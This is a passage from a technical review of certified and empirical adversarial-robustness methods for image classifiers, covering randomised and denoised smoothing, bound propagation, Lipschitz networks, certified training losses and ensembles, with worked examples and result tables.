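The top row gives the largest radius that any image can reach at these settings. If the true probability were *p*, a unanimous vote would occur with probability *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives *p* = 0.99993, which lies 3.81 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying 3.81 by the noise level of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.95. This limit is consistent with the 0% that Dhar and colleagues report at radius 1.0 for the same noise level.

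Adding samples raises the largest radius that can be certified very slowly. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of 0.62, a radius of 1 takes about 218,000 copies, and a radius of 1.25 takes about 24 million. More noise raises the limit in proportion, to 1.91 at σ = 0.5, but it also hides more of the image, which lowered clean accuracy by about ten points in Dhar and colleagues' figures.

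The strongest argument for smoothing is that it requires little change to the network. Cullen and colleagues point out that it works with almost any architecture, since the only necessary changes come before the input layer and after the output layer, and that the copies can run in parallel. Its main drawback is the time it takes. Few live systems could wait for 100,000 runs, so most would have to certify a test set in advance and run only the faster prediction procedure live. Skipping the vote and deploying the base network alone would save more time, but the smoothed classifier's certificate would not cover that network.

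### Denoised smoothing

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, which makes *p*A small and the radius small or zero. Training the classifier on noisy images can help. Denoised smoothing instead puts a separate noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together serve as the base classifier *f*. A poor denoiser reduces the radius but cannot make the certificate false.

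Diffusion models suit this job well. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise from them in many small steps, so its training covers a whole range of noise levels. At step *t* it expects an image of the form

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,I),$$

where the known number ᾱ*t* shrinks as the noise grows. Smoothing produces *x* + *ση*, with the picture at full strength. To match the two, the engineer picks the step at which (1 − ᾱ*t*)/ᾱ*t* equals σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱ*t*. (Both formulas must use the same pixel scale. Many diffusion models use values from −1 to 1, which doubles σ.) The model then estimates the clean picture in a single pass and the classifier labels it. Running the full chain of steps would be far too slow for 100,000 copies, and it could also invent details that were never in the original.

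*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used this method with ready-made models and no further training. It certified 71% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points better than any earlier method. The result strengthened the case for smoothing, because a team can now adopt better classifiers and denoisers as they appear. However, each noisy copy has to go through both networks, and good diffusion models are large.

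### Bound propagation

Smoothing suits the l2 norm and gives a guarantee at a stated confidence. For l-infinity changes, and for a proof with no sampling error, one can instead calculate limits on the network's possible outputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest way to do this, replaces each number inside the network with a lower and an upper limit and passes the limits from layer to layer.

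Consider a network with two inputs, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker who may change each by up to 0.1. Two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),$$

and the output is the margin *m* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.75, the score of the right label minus that of the wrong one. On the clean input, *h*₁ is 1, *h*₂ is 0 and the margin is 0.25, so the answer is right. The certifier has to show that *m* stays positive for every input the attacker can choose.

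Both input values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and their difference between −0.2 and 0.2. Setting negative values to zero puts *h*₁ in [0.8, 1.2] and *h*₂ in [0, 0.2]. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15, so IBP cannot certify the input.

The input is in fact robust. IBP combined the lowest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 0.4, with the highest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 0.6, and no input has both values. This kind of slack builds up over the layers of a deep network and makes the intervals useless unless the engineers trained the network to keep them narrow. Training losses for this purpose often mix bounds with attacks. IBP's advantage is that it is fast, taking about as much computation as two ordinary passes.

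**Linear relaxation.** A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The difference *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and over that range the straight line 0.5*z* + 0.1 never falls below max(0, *z*). Replacing *h*₂ with the line gives

$$m\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-\big(0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.1\big)-0.75\;=\;0.5x_1+1.5x_2-0.85.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals −0.05. That is closer to the true value than −0.15, but it is still not a proof.

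Branch and bound removes the remaining slack, which comes from the bend in *h*₂ at zero, by splitting the problem there. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, *h*₂ is exactly *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the margin is 2*x*₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05. If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, *h*₂ is 0 and the margin is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the input is certified robust.

Splitting one neuron here made two cases. Splitting thirty could make more than a billion, so a practical verifier has to avoid visiting most of them. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural-network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024. It starts from linear relaxation. When a neuron's contribution needs a line below the bend instead of above it, several slopes are valid, and the tool searches for the slope α that gives the best bound. It incorporates each split's conditions into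 the bound through multipliers β, so it can run large batches of cases on a graphics processor without solving a separate optimisation problem for each.

Tools of this kind handle convolutional networks with up to a few million parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model has a billion. The verifier may also run out of time and leave a robust image uncertified. Cullen and colleagues judge that bound-propagation methods use too much time and memory for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. They add that, until recently, few could handle activation functions other than ReLU. These limits matter little for a small network, such as one that reads a dozen sensor values, so an exact verifier is probably the best choice there.

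### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. If its Lipschitz constant is *L* in the l2 norm, a change of length *r* in the input moves the vector of scores by at most *Lr*. The margin between two scores can then shrink by at most √2*Lr*, because the worst movement lowers one score and raises the other equally. The certified radius is therefore

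$$R=\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If *L* is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.4, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.49. A single pass gives both the answer and the certificate, so a deployed system can check every input and abstain when the radius is too small.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit, but usually a very loose one. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, which would reduce the radius in the example to about 0.0005. Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at or below 1. Orthogonal layers are a good way to do this because they preserve the length of every vector, which also keeps the training signal from fading as it passes back through the network.

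Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, construct such a layer from an arbitrary matrix *V* with independent columns:

$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

The matrix *W* reverses the part of a vector that lies along the columns of *V* and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the vector's length. The exact formula matters for soundness. Some earlier designs approximate an orthogonal matrix iteratively, and Lai and colleagues note that stopping the calculation early can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1. The certificates would then be wrong, and the ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal the error.

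A limit on the rate of change is also a limit on what the network can learn. Lai and colleagues prove that such a network cannot keep widening its margins on every training image, so their training loss puts less weight on images whose margins are already wide. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. Their networks, BRONets, have 68 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 86 million for ImageNet. With generated images added to the training data, they achieved these results:

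| Test set | Clean accuracy | Certified, l2 0.14 | Certified, l2 0.28 | Certified, l2 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

The CIFAR-10 row compares well with plain smoothing, which certified 43.4% at a slightly larger radius of 0.5 and had only 75.3% clean accuracy. Plain smoothing, though, was trained without generated images. On ImageNet, however, denoised smoothing certified 71% at radius 0.5, more than three times the share BRONet certified at 0.42.

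Newer architectures may narrow the gap. *LipShiFT* (2025) adapts the vision transformer to the Lipschitz constraint but does not yet match the best convolutional designs. *LipNeXt* (2026) drops convolutions and scales to between one and two billion parameters. At an l2 radius of 1, it certifies up to 8 percentage points more of ImageNet than earlier Lipschitz models.

### Matching a component to the requirement

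Bound propagation is impractical for the marketplace because the photographs and any competent classifier are too large. A Lipschitz network would easily meet the two-second limit, but 52.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet suggests it may not reach the required 95%, even though detecting weapons is easier than sorting images into 1,000 categories. Denoised smoothing is the most promising source of certificates, provided that the system can process a few hundred noisy copies of each photograph within two seconds. An adversarially trained classifier would probably resist l-infinity attacks better, but the smoothing certificate would not apply to it.

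The table compares the component defences. The accuracy losses for adversarial training are Bunzel's l-infinity averages. The other losses are relative to RobustBench's undefended networks, which score 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on ImageNet. The IBP row uses Jiang and colleagues' l-infinity model.

| Component | Norm | Network size | Guarantee | Cost per input | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
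| Adversarial training | Any norm with a good attack | Up to a billion parameters | None | One pass | 8 points on CIFAR-10, 9 on ImageNet |
| Randomised smoothing | Mainly l2 | Any | Proof at 99.9% confidence | About 1,000 passes to predict, 100,000 to certify | 20 points on CIFAR-10 at noise 0.25 |
| IBP | Mainly l-infinity | Small, and trained for the purpose | Proof | About two passes | 43 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
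| Branch-and-bound verifier | Mainly l-infinity | Up to a few million parameters | Proof, unless time runs out | Seconds to minutes | None from the verifier itself |
| Lipschitz network | Mainly l2 | 68 to 86 million parameters; over a billion in 2026 | Proof | One pass | 8 points on CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet |

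## Combining the two during training

Verifiers can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks, while networks trained on interval bounds misclassify many more clean images. The leading training methods for l-infinity certificates therefore combine attacks and bounds in one loss. For l2 certificates, engineers can use attacks to train the classifier used in randomised smoothing.

### Two bounds on the worst-case loss

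Adversarial training and IBP training approximate the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss over the perturbation set *S*, from opposite sides:

$$L_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\;\le\;L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

An attack finds one altered input, and the loss there is at most the maximum loss over all allowed alterations. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the loss at the worst combination of values in its intervals, which is at least that maximum.

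The two-input network used earlier to explain bound propagation illustrates the difference. With two labels, the standard cross-entropy loss at margin *m* is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)).

| Input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, both values 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| Attacked, both values 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| IBP bound | −0.15 | 0.771 |

The attack finds the true minimum of 0.05 in this example, but it may not in a large network. Training on the IBP loss always lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but some of the effort goes into closing the gap between that bound and the true worst-case loss. In this example, IBP training would treat a robust input as misclassified and change the network to fix an error that exists only in the bounds.

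Although IBP is the loosest of the common bounds, it works better in training than tighter ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

### Interpolated losses

The simplest combination, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average of the two bounds:

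$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training and setting it to 1 gives pure IBP training. In the small example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.72. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) calls a loss "expressive" if it rises continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as α goes from 0 to 1. Another example is Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the two losses instead of adding them.

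SABR interpolates between adversarial training and IBP by shrinking the region that IBP covers. It finds an adversarial example, places a small box around it inside the full perturbation set, and propagates only that box through the network. A smaller box gives tighter bounds, but the loss doesn't cover the rest of the set.

Melis and colleagues varied α for a similar loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. As they reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, probably because an image must be correctly classified before its certificate counts, and then fell sharply. The best α depends on the radius, and for CIFAR-10 they chose 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

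An interpolated loss can be higher or lower than the worst-case loss, so a low value does not guarantee robustness. The certificates are still sound because they come from a verifier run on the trained network.

Network depth is a more serious limitation. De Palma and colleagues found that an untrained 18-layer network had an IBP loss more than 10¹⁰ times that of their seven-layer one. Researchers working on these losses therefore mostly use shallow networks and increase the training radius gradually from zero.

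### A robust teacher and a certifiable student

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones, so an engineer can use an adversarially trained network to help train a certifiable one. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-DIST, which trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. For each feature, CC-DIST forms an interval by mixing the student's value on an attacked image with the student's IBP limits. It then penalises the distance from the teacher's value to the further end of that interval, and adds this penalty to an interpolated loss.

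Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, matches the networks' output probabilities instead and keeps the teacher out of the bounds:

1. Train a teacher by adversarial training and freeze it.
2. For each training image *x*, attack the student with PGD to get *x*adv.
3. Measure how far the student's probabilities on *x*adv are from the teacher's on the clean *x*.
4. Propagate intervals through the student to get its IBP loss.
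5. Update the student on the weighted sum of the two.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Melis and colleagues prove that the first term has the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. That changes the target. Ordinary adversarial training demands 100% probability for the right label, so its loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. If the teacher gives 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the student's ideal gap between those two scores is ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother. (The first term is no longer strictly a lower bound on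 the worst-case loss, though it serves the same purpose.)

A student model has to be trained on attacked images to come close to its teacher's accuracy under attack. With the interval bound propagation (IBP) term removed, a student trained to match its teacher only on clean images had 0.52% accuracy under attack at 8/255, while one trained to match it on attacked images had 41.64%. The teacher's accuracy was 42.48%.

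Melis and colleagues used the same seven-layer architecture for teacher and student. These are the results with the full loss:

| Test set and l-infinity limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
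| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 2/255, the student's true robust accuracy on the test set lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, which leaves 331 of the 10,000 images undecided. The teacher's could be anywhere up to 72.41%, so it may well be the more robust network, but nobody can prove it. The student's certificates come with 9.5 points less clean accuracy and 4.0 points less accuracy under attack than the teacher has.

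At 8/255 only 85 images are undecided, but the student misclassifies almost half of the clean images. RobustBench's leading network, which is far larger, keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same limit, about twice the student's figure.

The teachers' "about 0%" rests on little evidence. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten samples, and it certified none of them within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a certifiable share of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Testing so few is understandable, because checking all 7,241 images that survived AutoAttack at 2/255 could take 84 days at that time limit if the images ran one after another, compared with the roughly three days it took to certify the student.

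Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with earlier methods on CIFAR-10. SortNet, in the last row, is a network whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change in the l-infinity norm.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
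| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Adding an attack term to IBP is clearly worthwhile at 2/255, where MTL-IBP gains 11 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, it gains about 6 points of clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy, and SortNet certifies more images than networks trained with any of the interpolated losses.

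The differences among the newest methods are small. Over three training runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.05%, with a spread of 0.90 points for MTL-IBP. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with their own teacher and AD-CERT's settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8%, 5.4 points below AD-CERT's. De Palma reported 64.6% for CC-DIST, so much of that gap may come from tuning, as Melis and colleagues partly acknowledge. CC-DIST is probably the better choice where clean accuracy matters more than certified accuracy.

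### Catastrophic overfitting

An IBP term can also help a team that needs no certificates. Training against one-step attacks takes much less compute than training against ten-step attacks, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden form of the gradient masking described earlier. The network gains robustness for a while, then loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks within a few iterations, though it still resists the one-step attack.

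Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused the collapse deliberately. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each label, and trained with one-step attacks. At attack limits of 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images did not collapse. The result with the patterns depended on their strength:

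- **Much weaker than the attack limit:** the network ignored the patterns and its robustness hardly changed.
- **Much stronger:** the network could classify robustly from the patterns alone.
- **About equal:** robust accuracy fell to zero.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the collapsed network on images carrying the wrong label's pattern to find out what it had learned. Before the collapse it used both the picture and the pattern, but afterwards it relied on the pattern alone. They conclude that the collapse is a shortcut that lets the network use easy features, which an attacker can erase, instead of harder, robust ones. They reproduced the effect on several other datasets. A training radius that is safe on CIFAR-10 may therefore be unsafe on a company's own images if those contain a similar pattern that reveals the label.

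De Palma and colleagues tested whether an IBP term prevents the collapse. With the simplest one-step attack on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network collapsed about halfway through training at an attack limit of 8/255, and by the third of 30 epochs at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP, suitably tuned, prevented both collapses. ForwAbs, a penalty they propose that needs less computation, also prevented both. It replaces every weight with its absolute value and passes the attack limit through the network once to estimate roughly how wide the IBP intervals would be.

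In a second experiment, they trained a seven-layer network for 160 epochs and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack with noise | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| The same with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
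| Pure IBP, no attack | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

Certified training matches multi-step training only with a shallow network, an easy dataset and a large radius. Exp-IBP also beat five-step PGD on average at all three CIFAR-10 radii. But a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius, and the networks in the 24/255 column don't improve on that enough to be worth deploying. At the usual radius of 8/255, ForwAbs makes no difference and pure IBP is 11 points worse than ten-step PGD.

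The IBP term can also do harm. On photographs of house numbers, the 18-layer network trained with noisy one-step attacks collapsed at 12/255 with MTL-IBP but not without it. Tuning for robustness alone also reduced clean accuracy considerably. For a large network, multi-step adversarial training is still the safer choice.

### Attacks on the smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds during training, because its certificate depends only on how consistently the network classifies noisy copies of an image. Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv in 2019 to improve that consistency with adversarial training. It attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the underlying network. The attacker looks for a change that lowers the right label's average probability over *m* noisy copies:

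$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;-\ln\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\Big),\qquad \eta_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The position of the logarithm matters. Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. An attack that averaged the two separate losses would give the second copy nine times as much weight in its gradient, although the network already gets that copy wrong. SmoothAdv takes the logarithm after averaging, so both copies count equally. (It uses probabilities because the votes themselves have no useful gradient.)

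Training on these examples raises the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly, which increases the certified radius. The ordinary smoothing certificate applies unchanged. The main disadvantage is the amount of computation training requires. Ten attack steps with four noisy copies each take 40 forward and backward passes per image before the weight update.

Later methods enlarge the radius in other ways. Consistency training penalises disagreement between the model's predictions on noisy copies of an input, without using an attack. Dual smoothing splits an image into two smaller ones and smooths each separately. Adaptive smoothing certifies defences that process the noisy input in several steps. In Dhar and colleagues' comparison at noise level 0.25, dual smoothing certified 50.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 0.5 and adaptive smoothing 51.4%, compared with 43.4%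 for plain smoothing.

### HyCAS: Lipschitz layers with internal noise

HyCAS, which Dhar and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, builds certified and empirical components into the architecture. It replaces each convolution with three parallel streams. The first is a convolution scaled to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the second is a similar convolution with randomly drawn filters. The third removes fine detail and mixes the colour or feature channels before convolving. Each stream then multiplies its features by a random mask with values between 0 and 1, which Dhar and colleagues call attention noise, and adds the result to the original features. This can double the stream's Lipschitz constant.

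If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, no input change smaller than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores can alter the answer. This certificate applies to scores averaged over the internal randomness. Dhar and colleagues also compute an ordinary smoothing certificate for the majority vote over noisy inputs.

They report these certified accuracies at noise level 0.25:

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
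|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing | 84.1% | 51.4% | 30.9% | 71.1% | 52.7% | 39.1% |
| HyCAS | 85.4% | 56.7% | 36.5% | 72.3% | 55.6% | 40.7% |

The comparison omits SmoothAdv. It also omits denoised smoothing with a diffusion model, which certified 71% of ImageNet at radius 0.5, though with much larger networks.

The certificate has two gaps. First, stacking blocks that each have a Lipschitz constant of 2 gives a bound far above 2 for the whole network. The training algorithm compensates by scaling down the last layer, but this shrinks the gap between the scores by the same factor, so it does not strengthen the certificate. Second, the proof requires masks that do not depend on the image, but those described in the appendix are computed partly from the image's features. An engineer would need to settle both points before relying on the certified figures.

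A further problem is that the certification algorithm returns the label with the larger radius, although the two certificates cover different classifiers. Suppose both classifiers label an image "cat", the smoothed one with radius 0.3 and the averaged one with radius 0.1. The algorithm returns "cat" with radius 0.3. If an attacker then changes the image by 0.25, the smoothed classifier still outputs "cat", perhaps with a remaining radius of 0.05, but the averaged one may now output "dog" with radius 0.1. The algorithm would then return "dog", even though the change is within the radius it certified for "cat". Deploying only one of the classifiers, with its own certificate, avoids this.

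Dhar and colleagues trained HyCAS adversarially and tested it empirically against l-infinity attacks using PGD, APGD (a stronger variant of PGD) and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 70.1%, compared with 66.7% without the attention noise and 57.5% for plain smoothing.

The attacks held the internal noise fixed while they searched for each adversarial example, and the paper describes no averaging over the randomness. An attacker who knows the defence would average the gradient over many random draws to find changes that work against most of them. Dhar and colleagues note that such attacks have often broken earlier randomised defences. Fixed noise does keep the gradients well defined, as they argue, but the gradient for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. The 70.1% is therefore a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and the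 3.4 points that the attention noise adds are the least certain part of it.

The certified and attack results also appear to come from separately trained networks. One training recipe uses Gaussian noise and the other uses adversarial examples. Clean accuracy on the same set of skin images is 97.2% in one table and 74.6% in another. The results don't show that a single HyCAS network achieves both the certified and the empirical robustness reported.

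HyCAS is also slow, raising the time for one pass of a standard ImageNet network from 4.6 to 68.3 milliseconds. If the passes ran one after another, a vote over 1,000 noisy copies would take about 68 seconds, well over the two-second limit in the marketplace.

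## Ensembles: when several models are harder to fool than one

The methods described so far improve a single network. An ensemble combines the answers of several, and researchers expect it to be more robust for two reasons. An adversarial example that fools one network may fail against others that have learned different features. Averaging also evens out the networks' errors, which makes the vote in randomised smoothing more consistent and enlarges the certified radius.

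### Different weaknesses

Suppose two networks classify an input with two values, and each has a margin of 0.5 between the right label and the wrong one. The first network's margin falls by whatever amount an attacker subtracts from the first value. The second network's margin depends on the second value in the same way. An attacker can fool either network alone with a change of l2 length 0.5.

The ensemble averages the two margins, so the attacker has to lower the two values by a total of 1. The smallest change that does this lowers each by 0.5 and has length √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Fooling the ensemble therefore takes a change 41% larger than fooling either network alone. If both networks depended on the same value, the ensemble would be no harder to fool than either one.

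The gain also depends on the norm. In the l-infinity norm, lowering both values by 0.5 counts as a change of 0.5, so this pair is no harder to fool than one network.

### A steadier vote under noise

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, train *k* networks that differ only in their random seed, average their scores, and smooth the result. On a noisy image, a network's margin varies for two reasons: chance in training and the noise itself. Suppose that one of these sources gives each network's margin a variance of *s*² and that any two networks have correlation ζ. The average then has variance

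$$\frac{1}{k^2}\Big(k\,s^2+k(k-1)\,\zeta s^2\Big)=s^2\,\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}.$$

This falls towards ζ*s*² as *k* grows. With up to 50 small CIFAR-10 networks, Horváth and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0 for the training part and 0.82 for the noise part. Noise that misleads one network therefore tends to mislead the others.

In a numerical example with two labels, the average margin is 1, each source contributes a variance of 1, the distributions are normal and the smoothing noise is σ = 0.25. The probability of the right label is Φ(1/√*v*), where *v* is the total variance, and the radius is σ/√*v*.

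| Networks | Training variance | Noise variance | Probability of the right label | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.818 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.849 | 0.258 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.862 | 0.272 |

In an example that Horváth and colleagues fitted to real networks, going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies of the input raised it by only 28%, because extra copies make the estimate of a probability more precise without changing the probability itself.

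These calculations average over training runs, so they overstate the ensemble's benefit. Once a network is trained, the training part of its margin is fixed. If its margin on this image equals the average of 1, only the noise part matters, and the variance of that part cannot fall below 0.82. The radius can then grow by a factor of at most 1/√0.82, or about 10%. Most of the gain in the table comes from avoiding a network that happens to be weak on a given image.

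The measured gains are also much smaller than 191%. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using ten 110-layer networks instead of one raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648, or 21%. With SmoothAdv training, the radius rose from 0.707 to 0.730, or 3%. One network with SmoothAdv training did better than ten without it, so a team should improve the training first.

Three to five networks give most of the benefit, but certification is slow. Horváth and colleagues needed 41 hours to certify 500 images with ten networks, about five minutes per image. Two shortcuts cut this by a factor of up to 67:

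- **Sampling in stages.** The engineer fixes a target radius and starts with 100 noisy copies. If these don't settle the matter, the certifier draws fresh batches of 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000. Each of the four stages gets a quarter of the allowed error probability.
- **Stopping at a consensus.** If the first five networks agree on a noisy copy, the system skips the other five. This can change the ensemble's answer, so the deployed system has to use the same rule as the certified one.

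*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) introduces SWEEN, which learns a weight for each network instead of averaging them equally. Its own shortcut reduced the network runs per image from 600,600 to 246,981 at σ = 0.25, but also lowered the average certified radius from 0.560 to 0.547. Horváth and colleagues object that SWEEN does not correct for repeated testing. In their view, its figures measure robustness across a dataset and are not high-confidence certificates for individual images.

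### Training the members to differ

Networks that differ only in their seed are still much alike. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, prove what a more robust ensemble needs. Let *m*ⱼ be network *j*'s margin between the right label and a given wrong one, measured in confidence, and let β limit how fast each network's gradient can change. An equally weighted ensemble of *N* networks that classifies *x* correctly is robust within radius *r* if, for every wrong label,

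$$\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla m_j(x)\Big\|_2\;\le\;\frac1r\cdot\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}m_j(x)\;-\;\beta r .$$

The ensemble can be robust only if the same inequality holds with +β*r* in place of −β*r*. In the two-network example, β is 0, the average margin is 0.5 and the average gradient has length 0.71, which gives *r* = 0.71 as before. The radius grows when the margins are large and when the gradients point in different directions, so that they partly cancel.

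The condition is too loose to serve as a certificate at large radii. Yang and colleagues prove that β is at most 2/σ² for smoothed networks. With that value, the right-hand side is negative for any radius above 0.71σ, even if every margin is 1, the maximum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition becomes coarse, and they compute their certificates with ordinary randomised smoothing.

Their method, Diversity Regularized Training (DRT), adds two penalties for each pair of networks that both classify a noisy training image correctly. One is the length of the sum of their margin gradients, and the other rises as their margins shrink. The table gives certified accuracy for ensembles of three:

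| Training | Networks | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ImageNet, radius 0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | One | 78.9% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 57.2% | 19.6% |
| | Three, averaged | 80.8% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% | 58.2% | 21.6% |
| | Three with DRT | 81.5% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% | 52.2% | 24.2% |
| SmoothAdv | One | 68.9% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% | 54.6% | 27.0% |
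| | Three, averaged | 71.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% | 55.2% | 28.2% |
| | Three with DRT | 72.6% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% | 49.8% | 30.4% |

Yang and colleagues call the gain from plain averaging marginal. That fits most of the table, though not the six points at radius 1.0 for networks trained on Gaussian noise. DRT adds much more at large radii on CIFAR-10, including a rise from 24.2% to 30.3% at radius 1.5. On ImageNet it gains two or three points at radius 2.0 and loses five or six at radius 0, which would be a poor exchange for most users. (Each row mixes noise levels. A network smoothed at σ = 0.25 cannot certify radius 2.0, and one smoothed at σ = 1.0 cannot reach 79% at radius 0, so no single system achieves a whole row.)

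### Several weak defences

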